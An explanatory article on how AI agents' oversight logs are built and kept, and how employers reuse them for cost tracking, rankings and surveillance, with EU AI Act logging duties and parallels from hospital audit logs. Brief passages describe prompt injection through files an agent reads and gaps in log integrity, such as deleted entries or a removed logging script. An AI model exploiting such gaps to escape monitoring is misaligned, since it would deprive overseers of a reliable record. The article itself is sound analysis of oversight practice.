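# Oversight logs of AI agents reused for business analytics and workplace surveillance

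## What an AI agent's oversight log contains and why it is kept

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, searching databases or sending messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and investigate faults in their own systems. An agent often acts on an employee's machine and under that employee's account, with all of the employee's permissions, so companies want to be able to check afterwards what it did. For this purpose they keep an oversight log, which records the agent's actions and the human instructions and approvals around them.

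Such a log also records what people did, including when someone gave the agent an instruction and when someone allowed a risky step. Employers can use those entries to control spending on AI or to rate staff, and software vendors can build products on them. Some people would let companies reuse the logs freely, others would confine them to oversight, and a third group would allow reuse on terms agreed with workers. Much of this dispute depends on what the logs contain.

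### One task, event by event

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and describes the records as semi-structured. The logging software records the type of each step, the model's name and which step led to which in a fixed format, alongside free text such as the user's question or a document that the agent retrieved. Each entry is called an *event*.

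An engineer might ask a coding agent to run a project's tests and report which ones fail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the log format of its coding agent, Claude Code, in enough detail to follow that request from start to finish.

Once a company has switched logging on, Claude Code's record of a task begins with a user-prompt event. This event records the time, the length of the prompt, the session, and an identifier that later events share until the next prompt. It leaves out the wording of the prompt unless someone has chosen to include it. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page lists separate switches for prompts, responses and the details of tool use, all off by default. This separates *content*, which is what someone wrote or produced, from *metadata*, which is who did it, when, with which tool and at what cost.

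Next the agent sends the prompt to the model, and the log records an event with the model's name, the duration of the request, an estimated cost in dollars and the token counts. A *token* is the unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, in which AI companies count and bill use. Tokens are counted separately for each call to the model, with no single count at the end of the task, and even this small job needs at least two calls. If the model returns text, another event records the length of that text, excluding the model's reasoning and its requests to use tools.

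Here the model mainly returns a tool call, a request to run the test command. Commands can do damage, so under many settings Claude Code stops and asks the engineer. An optional tracing feature times this pause separately from the command's execution. Documentation from Fiddler, which sells AI monitoring software, describes the entry as containing both the waiting time and the user's decision. When the engineer agrees, another event records the decision and its origin, which may be the person or a rule in the settings. Together these entries form the *approval record*, which is evidence that a person allowed or refused a proposed action and of how long the answer took.

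The command then runs, and the log records a tool-result event with the tool's name, whether it succeeded, its run time in milliseconds, and the sizes of its input and output. If the engineer had refused, the log would show only the refusal in place of this event. The model receives the test output in a second call, the log records the tokens that call uses, and the engineer reads that two tests fail.

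| Event | What it describes about the agent | What it describes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The session in which it will work | When the person asked, length of the prompt; its wording if switched on |
| Call to the model | Model, duration, tokens, estimated cost | Whose request caused the cost |
| Model's output | Length of the text; its wording if switched on | Whose question it answers |
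| Wait for approval | Which tool is waiting | How long the person took |
| Decision | Which tool may run | Yes or no, and whether it came from the person or a setting |
| Tool result | Success or failure, run time, size of input and result | Whose permission it ran under |

Almost every row in the log also records something about a person. Spencer Niemi, writing for the search and security software company Elastic, notes that every event from Claude Code and from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, includes the user's identity, with email address and organisation. An employer can therefore use the recorded cost of model calls to see what one engineer spent in an afternoon.

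Log entries cannot always be traced to a person's request. When colleagues call on Claude from a shared chat channel, it works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who asked. Claude Code also writes "user prompt" events for turns that it starts on its own, so not every such event records a human instruction.

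Other companies' logs are similar but have different defaults. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes nine event types for an agent that handles incidents in cloud systems, including tool executions, model calls with token counts, and a person's approvals and rejections. Logging starts automatically for every such agent, and the standard fields for a tool call include its arguments and output, so the log contains content as well as metadata by default.

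### What companies use the log to find out

Organisations keep agent logs to detect misuse, reconstruct incidents and prove who authorised what. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* gives an unusually concrete account of the first two. Elastic had given hundreds of its developers Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and then realised that it had no record of what the agent did. Its existing security software was little help because the agent works under the developer's account and inside programs the developer launched, so its commands look exactly like the developer's own.

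To detect misuse, Elastic's security team wanted to be able to find which machines had run an agent that read a file of private keys in the past week. Such reads have to be judged in context, because agents routinely open files with passwords and connection settings that they need to work. Elastic advises learning the normal rate first. If a machine usually shows about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour outside the project's own folders are worth checking. To recognise unusual activity this way, a team must also log people's ordinary work.

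After an incident, an investigator needs to know whether a person typed a harmful command or a model generated it, perhaps after the agent had read a file in which an attacker had hidden instructions. The shared identifier helps because it lets an administrator reconstruct everything the agent did in response to one prompt, according to Anthropic's help pages for Cowork.

Proof that an action was authorised rests on the approval record, which is weaker evidence than it may look because many actions run under an earlier permission, without anyone being asked. In one mode of Cowork, a second AI system, a classifier, judges whether a tool call may go ahead. Anthropic states that the event's source is then "config", the same label as for a settings rule, and only an additional field shows that the classifier was involved. An investigator who read only "accept" could credit a person with a decision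 that no person made. Elastic's log can't show whether a person approved an action, because it collects no event for a person's approval.

Elastic's log grew quickly. A script of about 280 lines runs whenever Cursor reaches certain points in its work, such as before a command or after a file edit, and logs one event each time. The company tested it on one laptop for about six weeks, then installed it across its whole fleet of machines in May. Within a week it had logged nearly a million events. After two months it had logged over 13 million, from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. (Elastic's post is undated, but its sample entry is from June 2026.) That is roughly 14,000 events per user, or about 240 a day, counting weekends. The number of actions is smaller, since one command can produce an event before it runs and another after.

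Elastic's log lines include the user's name and email, the machine, the time, the command and the file path. Elastic left out prompts, model responses and file contents, but still calls the result "a detailed record of how individual engineers work".

### What the EU AI Act requires

Elastic chose to build its log, but European law will require logging for some AI systems. The EU AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI that is a safety component of a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk.

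The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These events must help to identify risks or substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and let the company that uses the system monitor its operation. The article mostly leaves the choice of fields open, except for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

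*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual technical log of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls doesn't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or faulty human oversight, which a list of tool calls doesn't capture. If that reading is right, compliance tends to require recording more about people.

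Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), which the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces, places the same duty on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its work. Other law, particularly data protection law, may provide otherwise. Under Article 21, a competent authority can demand access to the provider's logs by a reasoned request. Employers must also inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

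None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus did not rewrite Articles 12, 19 or 26. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, has the six-month minimum standing for providers and deployers alike. There are two qualifications at the edges:

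- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties for Annex I products because other EU law protects people equally well. It may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. That range includes the logging rule and the provider's duty to keep logs, but not the deployer's.
- A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

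An agent that runs software tests would not normally be high-risk, so much of the logging in ordinary offices will stay voluntary under this Act even after 2028.

### When a log is good evidence

Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence for the claims analysts base on them. A log's value as evidence also depends on its *record integrity*, the degree to which it is complete, accurate, protected from alteration, and still representative of what it is meant to show.

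A log is complete if it has an entry for every event it should cover. Elastic deliberately accepted some missing entries. If its logging script crashes, Cursor carries on with the action and the event goes unrecorded. Cursor can instead be set to block the action when the script fails, but then a fault in the logger stops an engineer's work. Elastic judged that developers would uninstall anything that slowed them down, which would have left far more events unrecorded.

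An entry can also be wrong without anyone having tampered with it. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code attached the name of an outside tool server to every model request that followed a call to that server, instead of only to those that used the server's result. This inflated figures for spending by server, and Anthropic tells administrators to expect a step down in their charts after the upgrade.

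The third part is protection from alteration. On Apple computers, Elastic's log sits for a while in a file that the developer can edit, before the company's software copies it to a central store. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the logging script. Elastic concedes this and relies on detecting it by looking for machines that stay active but stop sending events. That works against someone who stops the logging altogether, but it would do little against someone who deletes a few lines from the file.

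Representativeness is the hardest part to check, because every entry can be present, correct and unaltered while the log as a whole misleads. Elastic's central console covers only company accounts, so it can miss a developer who signs in to Cursor with a personal account. If engineers used personal accounts for their awkward or experimental work, the company's log would accurately record only their tidier work. A better script wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from people choosing which work to do where it is logged.

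### Secondary use

*Secondary use* is using a record for a purpose other than the one the company collected it for. Before its rollout, Elastic published an internal page on what it would collect, who could query it and why, and presented the log to its engineers as security telemetry. If a manager there ranked engineers by their number of agent events, that would be secondary use, even with no new fields in the log.

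Anthropic suggests that Cowork customers group cost figures by user to get a breakdown for each person. This is the primary use of the log if a company switched it on to control spending and told its staff so, but a secondary use if the company switched it on to catch attackers.

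## How oversight logs become reports on workers

A manager would learn little from reading an oversight log directly, because each event covers a single step, such as a command or a file edit. To produce a report on workers, software matches the events to a staff directory, groups them by person and day, turns the totals into rates and rankings, and shows these to managers. A company that already keeps the log needs only the staff directory and some arithmetic to do this. The results are *usage analytics*, figures computed from logs about how much, how well or at what cost people use AI.

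### From events to a ranking

Matching an event to a worker is usually easy, because the company's directory lists the email address in a Claude Code event alongside the person's name, department and manager. Some events lack an address, for example when a developer reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud service. In those cases, Anthropic tells administrators to add the person's identity themselves, and its example includes an identifier from the company directory. Customers who use Anthropic's own dashboard can skip this matching. According to Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend*, administrators can filter cost and output by the groups their IT department already maintains, so the breakdown follows the organisation chart.

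The software then adds up each person's events. Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API*, a guide for customers loading the figures into their own programs, defines each record as one user's activity on one day. A sample record from 2025 lists a user's email address, 15 sessions, 342 lines of code added, 128 lines removed, eight commits (saved sets of changes) and two pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a shared project), along with the tokens and estimated cost for each model. A manager can immediately compare one worker's record with another's, but an investigator couldn't reconstruct an incident from it because it no longer has the sequence of events.

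Claude Code can also export a person's active time, which excludes idle periods and separates the time the person spends typing and reading from the time the agent spends working. An employer can group this data by day to estimate how long each engineer spent directing the agent.

Such totals are easily turned into rates. Anthropic defines the "suggestion accept rate" as the percentage of Claude Code's suggestions that a team accepts. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* also lists cost per commit, cost per pull request, an estimated "productivity lift", a list of top spenders and a leaderboard. Anthropic explains elsewhere that the leaderboard ranks contributors by their use of Claude Code. Administrators can download the data behind it. An engineer's rank can fall without any change in her own work if her colleagues use the agent more.

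Finally, the figures reach people with authority over the worker. On Enterprise plans, owners see the whole dashboard and administrators see everything except spending. They can ask Claude questions instead of searching through tables. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* suggests asking "Who are our top spenders this month?" Employees on Enterprise plans with usage-based billing can also see their own figures if the employer leaves that view on. It has been on by default since 11 July 2026.

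### An invented week of approvals

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer's coding agent asks her for approval 120 times in one week. She allows 108 of the actions and refuses 12, with a median response time of 9 seconds. Her refusal rate is 10%, compared with her team's average of 3%.

Her manager could take the 10% as a sign of careful oversight or of obstruction, since either could produce that rate. Perhaps the agent tried to delete a folder that other people needed, or to send data outside the company, and she stopped it each time. In that case, the colleagues who refuse 3% may be approving things they haven't read. Or perhaps the 12 commands were routine, the agent had to find slower ways of doing the same work, and the engineer prefers to write code herself.

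Her median response time of 9 seconds doesn't show whether she reviewed the requests carefully. Nine seconds is ample for a command that runs the tests but far too short for a 60-line script. The median also doesn't show how she divided her attention, since she could have spent two minutes on each of the 12 refusals without changing it. And each response time includes any time she spent away from her desk before answering.

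To choose between the two readings, the manager would need to know which commands she refused. Tool details are off by default, so Claude Code's log identifies only the tool, not the command. This protects the engineer's privacy, but it also means the manager can't interpret the number he has. To judge her work more fairly, the company would have to record more of it.

Even the count of refusals can be inaccurate. Anthropic treats a request that the user dismissed without answering as a rejection, although the source field distinguishes it from a "No". Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also labelled some technical failures of the approval request as rejections by the user. An analyst who counted every "reject" could therefore overstate how often the engineer refused.

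The analyst also chooses the denominator. Suppose 480 more of the agent's actions ran that week under rules she had saved earlier, without asking her. The log contains an "accept" for each of these too. Dividing her refusals by all 600 decisions gives a refusal rate of 2%, below the team's average. To count only her own answers, an analyst would have to filter by the source of each decision. A colleague who told the agent never to ask again would have few refusals under either method, because he would have few chances to refuse.

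### Audit records and usage analytics

AI companies generally offer administrators two kinds of product. Audit or compliance records keep individual events for security staff, lawyers or investigators to examine. Usage analytics give managers totals and comparisons. The main products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft divide as follows.

| Product | Main use | What it holds about a person |
|---|---|---|
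| Claude Code events | Audit | Each tool call and permission decision, with email address; wording optional |
| Claude Code metrics | Usage analytics | Cost, tokens, changed lines, active time and decisions on file edits, with email address |
| Claude analytics dashboard | Usage analytics | Spending by user and model, top spenders, leaderboard |
| Claude smart reports | Usage analytics | Summaries of sessions, ranked by cost |
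| OpenAI's enterprise work logs | Compliance | Prompts and the agent's responses |
| OpenAI's admin console | Usage analytics | Credits used by each person, product and model; top users |
| Microsoft Purview | Compliance | Prompts to the Copilot assistant and its answers |

The two Claude Code rows draw on the same activity. Anthropic calls Claude Code's events "the audit data source for Claude Code activity" and explains how to send them to a security team's monitoring system. After each request to the model, the program writes an audit event with the estimated cost and increases a cost counter. When an engineer accepts or rejects a file edit, it writes a decision event and increases a decision counter, so the same decision is recorded for the security team and counted for her manager. Anthropic recommends using the cost counter to follow trends "across teams or individuals" and the count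 of changed lines to measure productivity.

The dashboard's figures are harder to trace. Anthropic's guide lists the suggestion accept rate but doesn't explain whether the rate comes from the same decision events or how it treats automatic approvals. A company that computed its own rate from the audit log could get a different result for the same engineers.

OpenAI expanded its console on 18 June 2026. Administrators can now break down the use of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by individual, product and model (Singh, 2026, *OpenAI introduces enhanced usage analytics, AI spending controls for ChatGPT Enterprise*, Reuters). They can also follow trends and identify the top users. The console counts credits, the units in which OpenAI charges its business customers.

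In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, the writer Sam Illingworth (2026) quotes OpenAI's enterprise documentation on the work logs it keeps for compliance, which capture "Work user prompts and agent responses". He also writes that Microsoft's Purview audits every interaction with Copilot and copies prompts and answers to a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. OpenAI's console and work logs cover the same people doing the same work, but neither Singh nor Illingworth explains whether OpenAI computes the console figures from the logs.

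### Anthropic's smart reports

Smart reports, which Anthropic released on 28 October 2026 for customers on its Enterprise plan, go further than counting. An administrator picks a team, a period of up to 28 days and the products to cover. According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, Claude then reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups the sessions by kind of work, and totals the cost of each kind. Clicking on a kind of work shows its sessions ranked by cost, each with its date and a one-paragraph summary.

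This feature draws on the content of what people write, so a company could keep the wording of prompts out of its audit log and still give its managers summaries of that content. The feature is off until the customer switches it on. Each organisation can run ten free reports a month, which is too few for daily tracking but plenty for a monthly review.

In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, Joe Wilkins (2026), a reporter at the technology site Futurism, regards the product as surveillance. He objects that managers can sort workers' AI output by cost and use this to monitor how efficient each employee seems. He also doubts that Anthropic's promise to anonymise sessions will hold, because others easily used ordinary language models to identify participants in an earlier set of the company's supposedly anonymous data.

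The protections are more specific than his account suggests, and in one respect weaker. InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026), which relays a Mashable article, reports that names are hidden at first but that an employer can reveal them. The system records who views the names, and it rejects questions about sensitive topics such as race and gender identity. For conversations that Claude classifies as personal, the report gives only their number and total cost. These measures would stop a manager from casually reading about an employee's illness. They protect ordinary work less, because in a team of five a summary and a date will often identify the author even if the name is hidden.

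Among the "pain points" covered in the reports, Anthropic lists "approval or sign-in gating", alongside failed tools and repeated rework. In an oversight log, a pause for approval is evidence that a person had the chance to stop the agent, but an efficiency report can present the same pause as a delay to remove. Some pauses should be removed, because nobody benefits from repeatedly approving the same harmless command. But a manager who knows only how much time the pauses took can't tell those cases from the ones where the check mattered.

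Owners can now also allow team leads who aren't administrators to run reports on their own groups, according to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026). Anthropic's reason is that the people closest to the work should act on the findings, but these people often also write the appraisals of that work.

### From cost allocation to discipline

**Cost allocation** has the mildest consequences for a worker, and companies have a plain reason to do it. Spending on coding agents has risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to figures from Jellyfish, which makes tools for software developers. Сизов (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic запустила систему моніторингу витрат на ШІ для різних компаній*, an account of TechCrunch's report on the October launch of Anthropic's cost monitoring system. Anthropic's spending export has a row for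 each person and model, with the email address, number of requests, tokens, and cost before and after discounts. A finance department can use it to charge each team for what it used.

The worker may then hit a spending limit or have to explain why she needs more. OpenAI lets employees request extra credits and give their reasons, and Anthropic lets administrators cap spending for an individual or for everyone in a group. A high figure doesn't prove waste. Anthropic advises customers to measure the cost of an outcome instead of counting tokens, and warns that a cheap model can cost more on a hard task because it needs more attempts and more human correction.

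**Adoption figures** show who uses the tools and how often. Anthropic's dashboard counts weekly active members, the share of people with at least one session, and the top members by number of chats. Many companies use such figures to plan. Michele Bleser, a vice president at the consulting firm Slalom, says that smart reports help it decide where training would do the most good. The same data also identify individuals who barely use AI, and a company can press them to use it more. Amazon's leaderboard of token use created this pressure by making the comparison visible. An employee can then face contradictory demands, because a large token total looks bad in a report on costs and good in a report on adoption.

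**Performance rating** affects pay and promotion. Anthropic states that smart reports "should not be used for evaluating individual performance or making employment decisions", but a manager who has read a report can't forget it when writing an appraisal. The instruction covers only smart reports. Anthropic's guide to its analytics dashboard has no similar warning, although the dashboard names individuals and ranks them by output.

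How often employers rate people on agent logs is unknown, but there are examples from comparable records. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, told the Associated Press that her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and questioned in her performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. She often needed interpreters, and her patients had chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, according to the AP story published by ABC News as *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026). The recorded times may have been accurate, but they left out the reasons behind them, as the hypothetical engineer's 10% does. This is one worker's account of appointment records, so it shows how an employer can use timing data, but not that employers use AI logs the same way.

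**Discipline** is the most serious use and has the least public evidence. On 30 September 2026, Illingworth wrote that he knew of no case in which an employer had been shown to have read what someone typed into a company AI tool and disciplined them for it. His statement covers only the contents of prompts, so it would not include a warning for spending too much or for approving a command that destroyed data. Employers do not normally publish disciplinary decisions, so a case may become public only if the worker goes to a tribunal or the press.

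The nearest case he describes concerns messages between colleagues. After one report of misuse at a contact centre in Dundee, the British telecoms company BT searched three months of Microsoft Teams messages and dismissed two employees for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had approached the matter "with a completely closed mind". BT needed only the report and a searchable store of messages, not a dashboard or a ranking. A compliance archive of AI prompts would allow the same kind of search.

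Disciplining a worker based on an oversight log is not always secondary use. An employer who uses the log to discover that someone deliberately had an agent copy customer data is using it as intended. The dispute is about employers who use the same log to find out who works slowly.

### What AI developers do with the records

Like employers, the companies that make the agents have an interest in these records. They can use them to improve their products, do research and train models, and the rules differ for each use.

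Anthropic collects its own operational data from Claude Code for product analytics, separately from the log that a customer exports. Anthropic's data omits some details that the customer's log can include. For example, if a customer chooses to label events with the name of the code repository, those labels go only to the customer.

Anthropic also studies usage to learn about the labour market. In research on Claude Code, it compared users by expertise and found only a modest gap between experts and people of intermediate skill. Understanding the problem mattered more for success than training in programming. The comparison depends on inferring from coding sessions how well people understand their own field. An employer with the same sessions and a list of names could try to make the same inference about each member of staff.

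Outside researchers have begun similar work. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) names three partners in a pilot: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Training has stricter conditions. On consumer accounts, Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions to improve Claude only if the user allows it, and separates them from the user's identity before anyone reviews them. For the new business reports, Сизов notes, Anthropic has said it won't train on the data by default. If an engineer does company work through a personal account, as Elastic feared its developers might, she, not her employer, decides through her privacy setting whether Anthropic may train on the session.

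Developers want records for oversight too. Anthropic argues that it can't easily detect stolen customer passwords, or agents that attack other systems, without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. But many business customers don't want it to keep their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes to store the monitoring data in cloud systems that the customer controls, which would limit what Anthropic holds. The plan doesn't by itself limit what an employer may do with those records.

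Meta's programme to capture its employees' keystrokes, which began in 2026, is a different case. Meta collected the keystrokes to train AI agents, so the commercial use was the original purpose, and staff had not first been told that the record was for checking an agent's actions. Employees can still object to the collection itself, or to having no real choice about it, but they can't object that Meta diverted a safety record to another use. They could object to a change of purpose if Meta later used the keystrokes to rate employees.

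## The case for reusing the logs

Suppose a company keeps its oversight log only to investigate incidents. In a year without incidents, nobody opens it. The company still pays for storage and for engineers to maintain the logging software, and an unread log is easy to cut when budgets tighten. If an update breaks logging on some machines, the company may not find out until an investigator looks for the missing entries.

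People who favour reuse argue that daily readers would keep missing or wrong entries from going unnoticed. If the finance department uses the log to charge each team for its AI use, a team whose entries disappear stops getting a bill, and someone asks why. Finance staff would also have a reason to query inflated figures, such as Claude Code's mistaken costs for outside tool servers. Departments that depend on the log will help pay for it and complain when it is wrong, so the security team gets a better record than it could maintain alone.

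Employers also have to account for what they spend on AI, and the logs already hold the figures. *AI Audit Logs*, a guide from Credal, which sells software for managing agents, recommends using logs to find "runaway agents, unusual spikes and which teams drive spend". Runaway agents are a problem for oversight as well as for the budget, and whoever watches the costs may be the first to notice an agent that repeats a failed task all night. Credal adds that logs are more reliable than surveys, because people tend to report their most recent or memorable experiences with AI instead of the most useful ones.

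If an employer can't use the oversight log, it may buy something more intrusive. Employee monitoring products can record keystrokes, screens and the websites people visit. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, analysts expect the market for these products to exceed $4 billion in 2026. In the same article, Michele Molè, who studies employment law at the University of Groningen, says that adding such an app can be as easy as downloading Spotify. An agent's log covers only the work that people do with the agent, and the company already has it.

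But how intrusive monitoring feels depends partly on who sees the data. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) summarises a scenario study with 886 participants by the university's psychologists Wolff and Niessen. When managers had access to the data, employees felt a greater invasion of privacy, worried more about being judged and accepted the monitoring less. Reuse usually gives managers that access, so even if keeping one log intrudes less than keeping two, it will probably bother people more once their manager can read it.

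Finally, the logs can help workers by supporting their complaints of overload. An employer can easily dismiss such complaints when the only evidence is workers' word that they are tired, but would find it harder to dismiss a log showing one engineer answering approval requests for five agents until ten every night. American hospitals are the best place to test this, because they have kept audit logs for security for about twenty years and have let researchers and managers use them to measure work.

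### Security logs in American hospitals

Since 2005, the Security Rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) has required healthcare organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Rule, Chiang and Hribar explain in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* that nearly every electronic health record system in the country now logs who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did in it. Hospitals use these logs to check for improper access, such as an employee reading a neighbour's file.

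The same entries form a timeline of a clinician's day. Researchers had usually studied such days by following clinicians with a stopwatch, which is slow and expensive, or by asking them to estimate their own time. An observer's presence can also change what people do. The 2026 study *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* describes the logs as a "non-invasive" alternative. Using them avoids the observer's influence, at least while clinicians don't expect to be judged by the result.

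*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviews how far this reuse had spread. It identifies 102 studies published between July 2019 and December 2021. In 61, the researchers calculated their own measures from the logs. Another 40 used measures supplied by the companies that make the record systems, and one used both.

Companies such as Epic and Cerner had begun to turn the logs into weekly or monthly figures on dashboards for hospital administrators, much as AI companies now do with usage analytics. Researchers quickly took up these measures. When Rule and his co-authors extended their search to earlier years, they found only four more studies that used them, the oldest from 2018. Studies of the raw audit logs also increased, from 33 in the two and a half years before July 2019 to 53 in the two and a half years after.

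### What the logs revealed about workload

Anaesthetists in the United States bill for each operation by adding up three numbers: 0 to 3 units for how ill the patient is, usually 3 to 20 base units for how complex the procedure is, and one unit for every 15 minutes. If a patient scores 3 out of 5 for illness, a two-hour operation with a base value of 5 earns 14 units, with 1 for illness, 5 for complexity and 8 for time.

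In *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*, Lou, Baratta and colleagues (2023) used audit logs to test whether this formula matches the work. They studied the logs of 405 anaesthesia clinicians at eight hospitals and surgical centres from August 2019 to February 2020, covering 31,688 operations and about 8.3 million actions. For each operation, they counted every action the anaesthesia team logged before, during and after it, and used the total as a measure of workload.

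Logged workload and billed units had a correlation of 0.91 when averaged by type of procedure (1 would be a perfect correlation), but only 0.75 for individual operations. To find out why, Lou and colleagues expressed both measures in standard deviations and estimated how much each part of the formula contributed to them.

| One extra unit of | Adds to billed workload | Adds to logged workload |
|---|---|---|
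| Patient's illness | 0.106 | 0.162 |
| Complexity of the procedure | 0.106 | 0.033 |
| Time (15 minutes) | 0.106 | 0.094 |

The billed workload figures are equal because the formula gives each unit the same weight. Compared with the logs, the formula overvalues the procedure's complexity about threefold and undervalues the patient's illness by about a third. If logged actions are a fair measure of effort, anaesthetists earn too little for very ill patients having minor operations and too much for healthy patients having major ones.

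The logs also showed that in nearly half of the operations, someone on the team had opened the patient's record at least 12 hours before the anaesthetic began. The formula doesn't count this preparation separately; the base units are meant to cover it, however long it takes.

This benefits workers by giving them numbers to use in arguments about pay. Its main weakness is the assumption that clicks are proportional to work. Anaesthetists spend only about a quarter of their time using the record system, and the log doesn't record much of the rest, including talking to surgeons, moving patients and staying alert. Lou and colleagues measured teams and operations without rating individuals. A company could similarly use agent logs to compare how many approvals different kinds of task require, without looking at who gave them.

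Nurses rarely appear in this research. Every study in the 2022 review that used only the companies' measures was limited to doctors and other senior clinicians such as nurse practitioners. Xia, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover*, used the raw logs to study 432 nurses at a large medical centre in St. Louis, of whom 84 left during 2022. For each nurse who left, they examined a six-week period ending six weeks before the departure, to avoid capturing changes in behaviour that followed the decision to leave. For each nurse who stayed, they chose a six-week period at random.

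The nurses who left spent about as much time in the record system as those who stayed (257 minutes per shift, compared with 261), and both groups opened the charts of six patients. A manager who looked only at these totals, and not at the kind of work, would have seen nothing wrong. But nurses with a relatively high share of medication tasks (12% of their logged actions) had more than twice the odds of leaving as nurses with a low share (7%), after adjustment for experience, shifts and total activity.

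The medication tasks may not have caused the nurses to leave. Nurses who give more drugs often have sicker patients, and Xia and colleagues couldn't measure how sick the patients were. They suggest that hospitals could use such patterns to identify nurses at risk of leaving, but they didn't test whether the patterns predict departures among other nurses. The researchers used anonymised data, but a hospital would know the nurses' names and could lighten their medication rounds or stop investing in their training.

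Some findings about overload also depend on how researchers define working hours. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which female doctors spent more time than male doctors in the record system after hours and at weekends. That could expose an unfair burden. But the studies in the review that defined "after hours" by the clock used seven different periods, and a doctor who works evening clinics would look overworked under most of them.

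One research group found that female doctors spent longer than male doctors in the record system during working hours, which it defined by clock time. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours*, the group's later study of paediatricians, used the doctors' actual schedules and found no association between sex and use of the system. The researchers think clock time may have biased their earlier result.

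### Logged time and observed time

To measure how long someone works, an analyst has to decide what the gaps between log entries mean. A three-minute gap may mean that a doctor was reading a long note or had left the room. Epic counts time as active only if clicks or keystrokes come less than five seconds apart. Cerner allows gaps of up to 45 seconds, and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. If a doctor reads a test result for 40 seconds without touching anything, that time counts as active in Cerner but not in Epic.

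The earlier review by Rule and colleagues found a few studies that had checked logged times against a human observer. The results varied widely.

| What researchers timed | Logged time compared with observed time |
|---|---|
| Use of the record system per visit | From 43% too high to 33% too low |
| Length of appointments | 4% too high, 14% too low and 29% too high in three comparisons |

Logs do better at recording when something happened. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared them with observers' notes from 101 patient visits. For events such as a patient's check-in or a doctor's log-in, the average difference was a minute or less. The logs had a time for every event in the record system, while the observers missed about a quarter of the log-ins.

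Logs can also disagree with what workers report. In *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, doctors' average estimate of their after-hours time in the record system exceeded the logged average by more than five hours. This fits Credal's view that surveys are unreliable, but the doctors may have included email and other digital paperwork that the log doesn't cover. An employer who trusted the log completely could use it to dismiss a justified complaint. Researchers in 17 of the studies in the 2022 review warned that log-based measures may undercount time in the system, while those in six warned of overcounting.

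Hospitals' experience gives mixed support to the idea that daily use improves a log. Reuse did create a community that cares about the data. UCSF's *National Research Network for EHR Audit Log Data* describes a group that began in 2018, has members from over 50 organisations, and holds monthly seminars on topics such as reducing errors. Researchers have since published *Guidance for reporting analyses of metadata on electronic health record use* (2024), which sets out how to describe such data so that others can repeat the analysis. Without the reuse, probably nobody would have checked the log by observing doctors and timing their work.

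Validation has not become more common as use has grown, though. In the earlier review, 19 of 85 studies (22%) validated their results in some way, nine of them by direct observation. In the later review, only eight of 102 (8%) reported a validation. One study cited an evaluation of Cerner's measures against direct observation of 337 clinicians, but Rule and colleagues note that the results had never been published. A hospital administrator who used Cerner's figures may therefore have had no way to find out how accurate they were.

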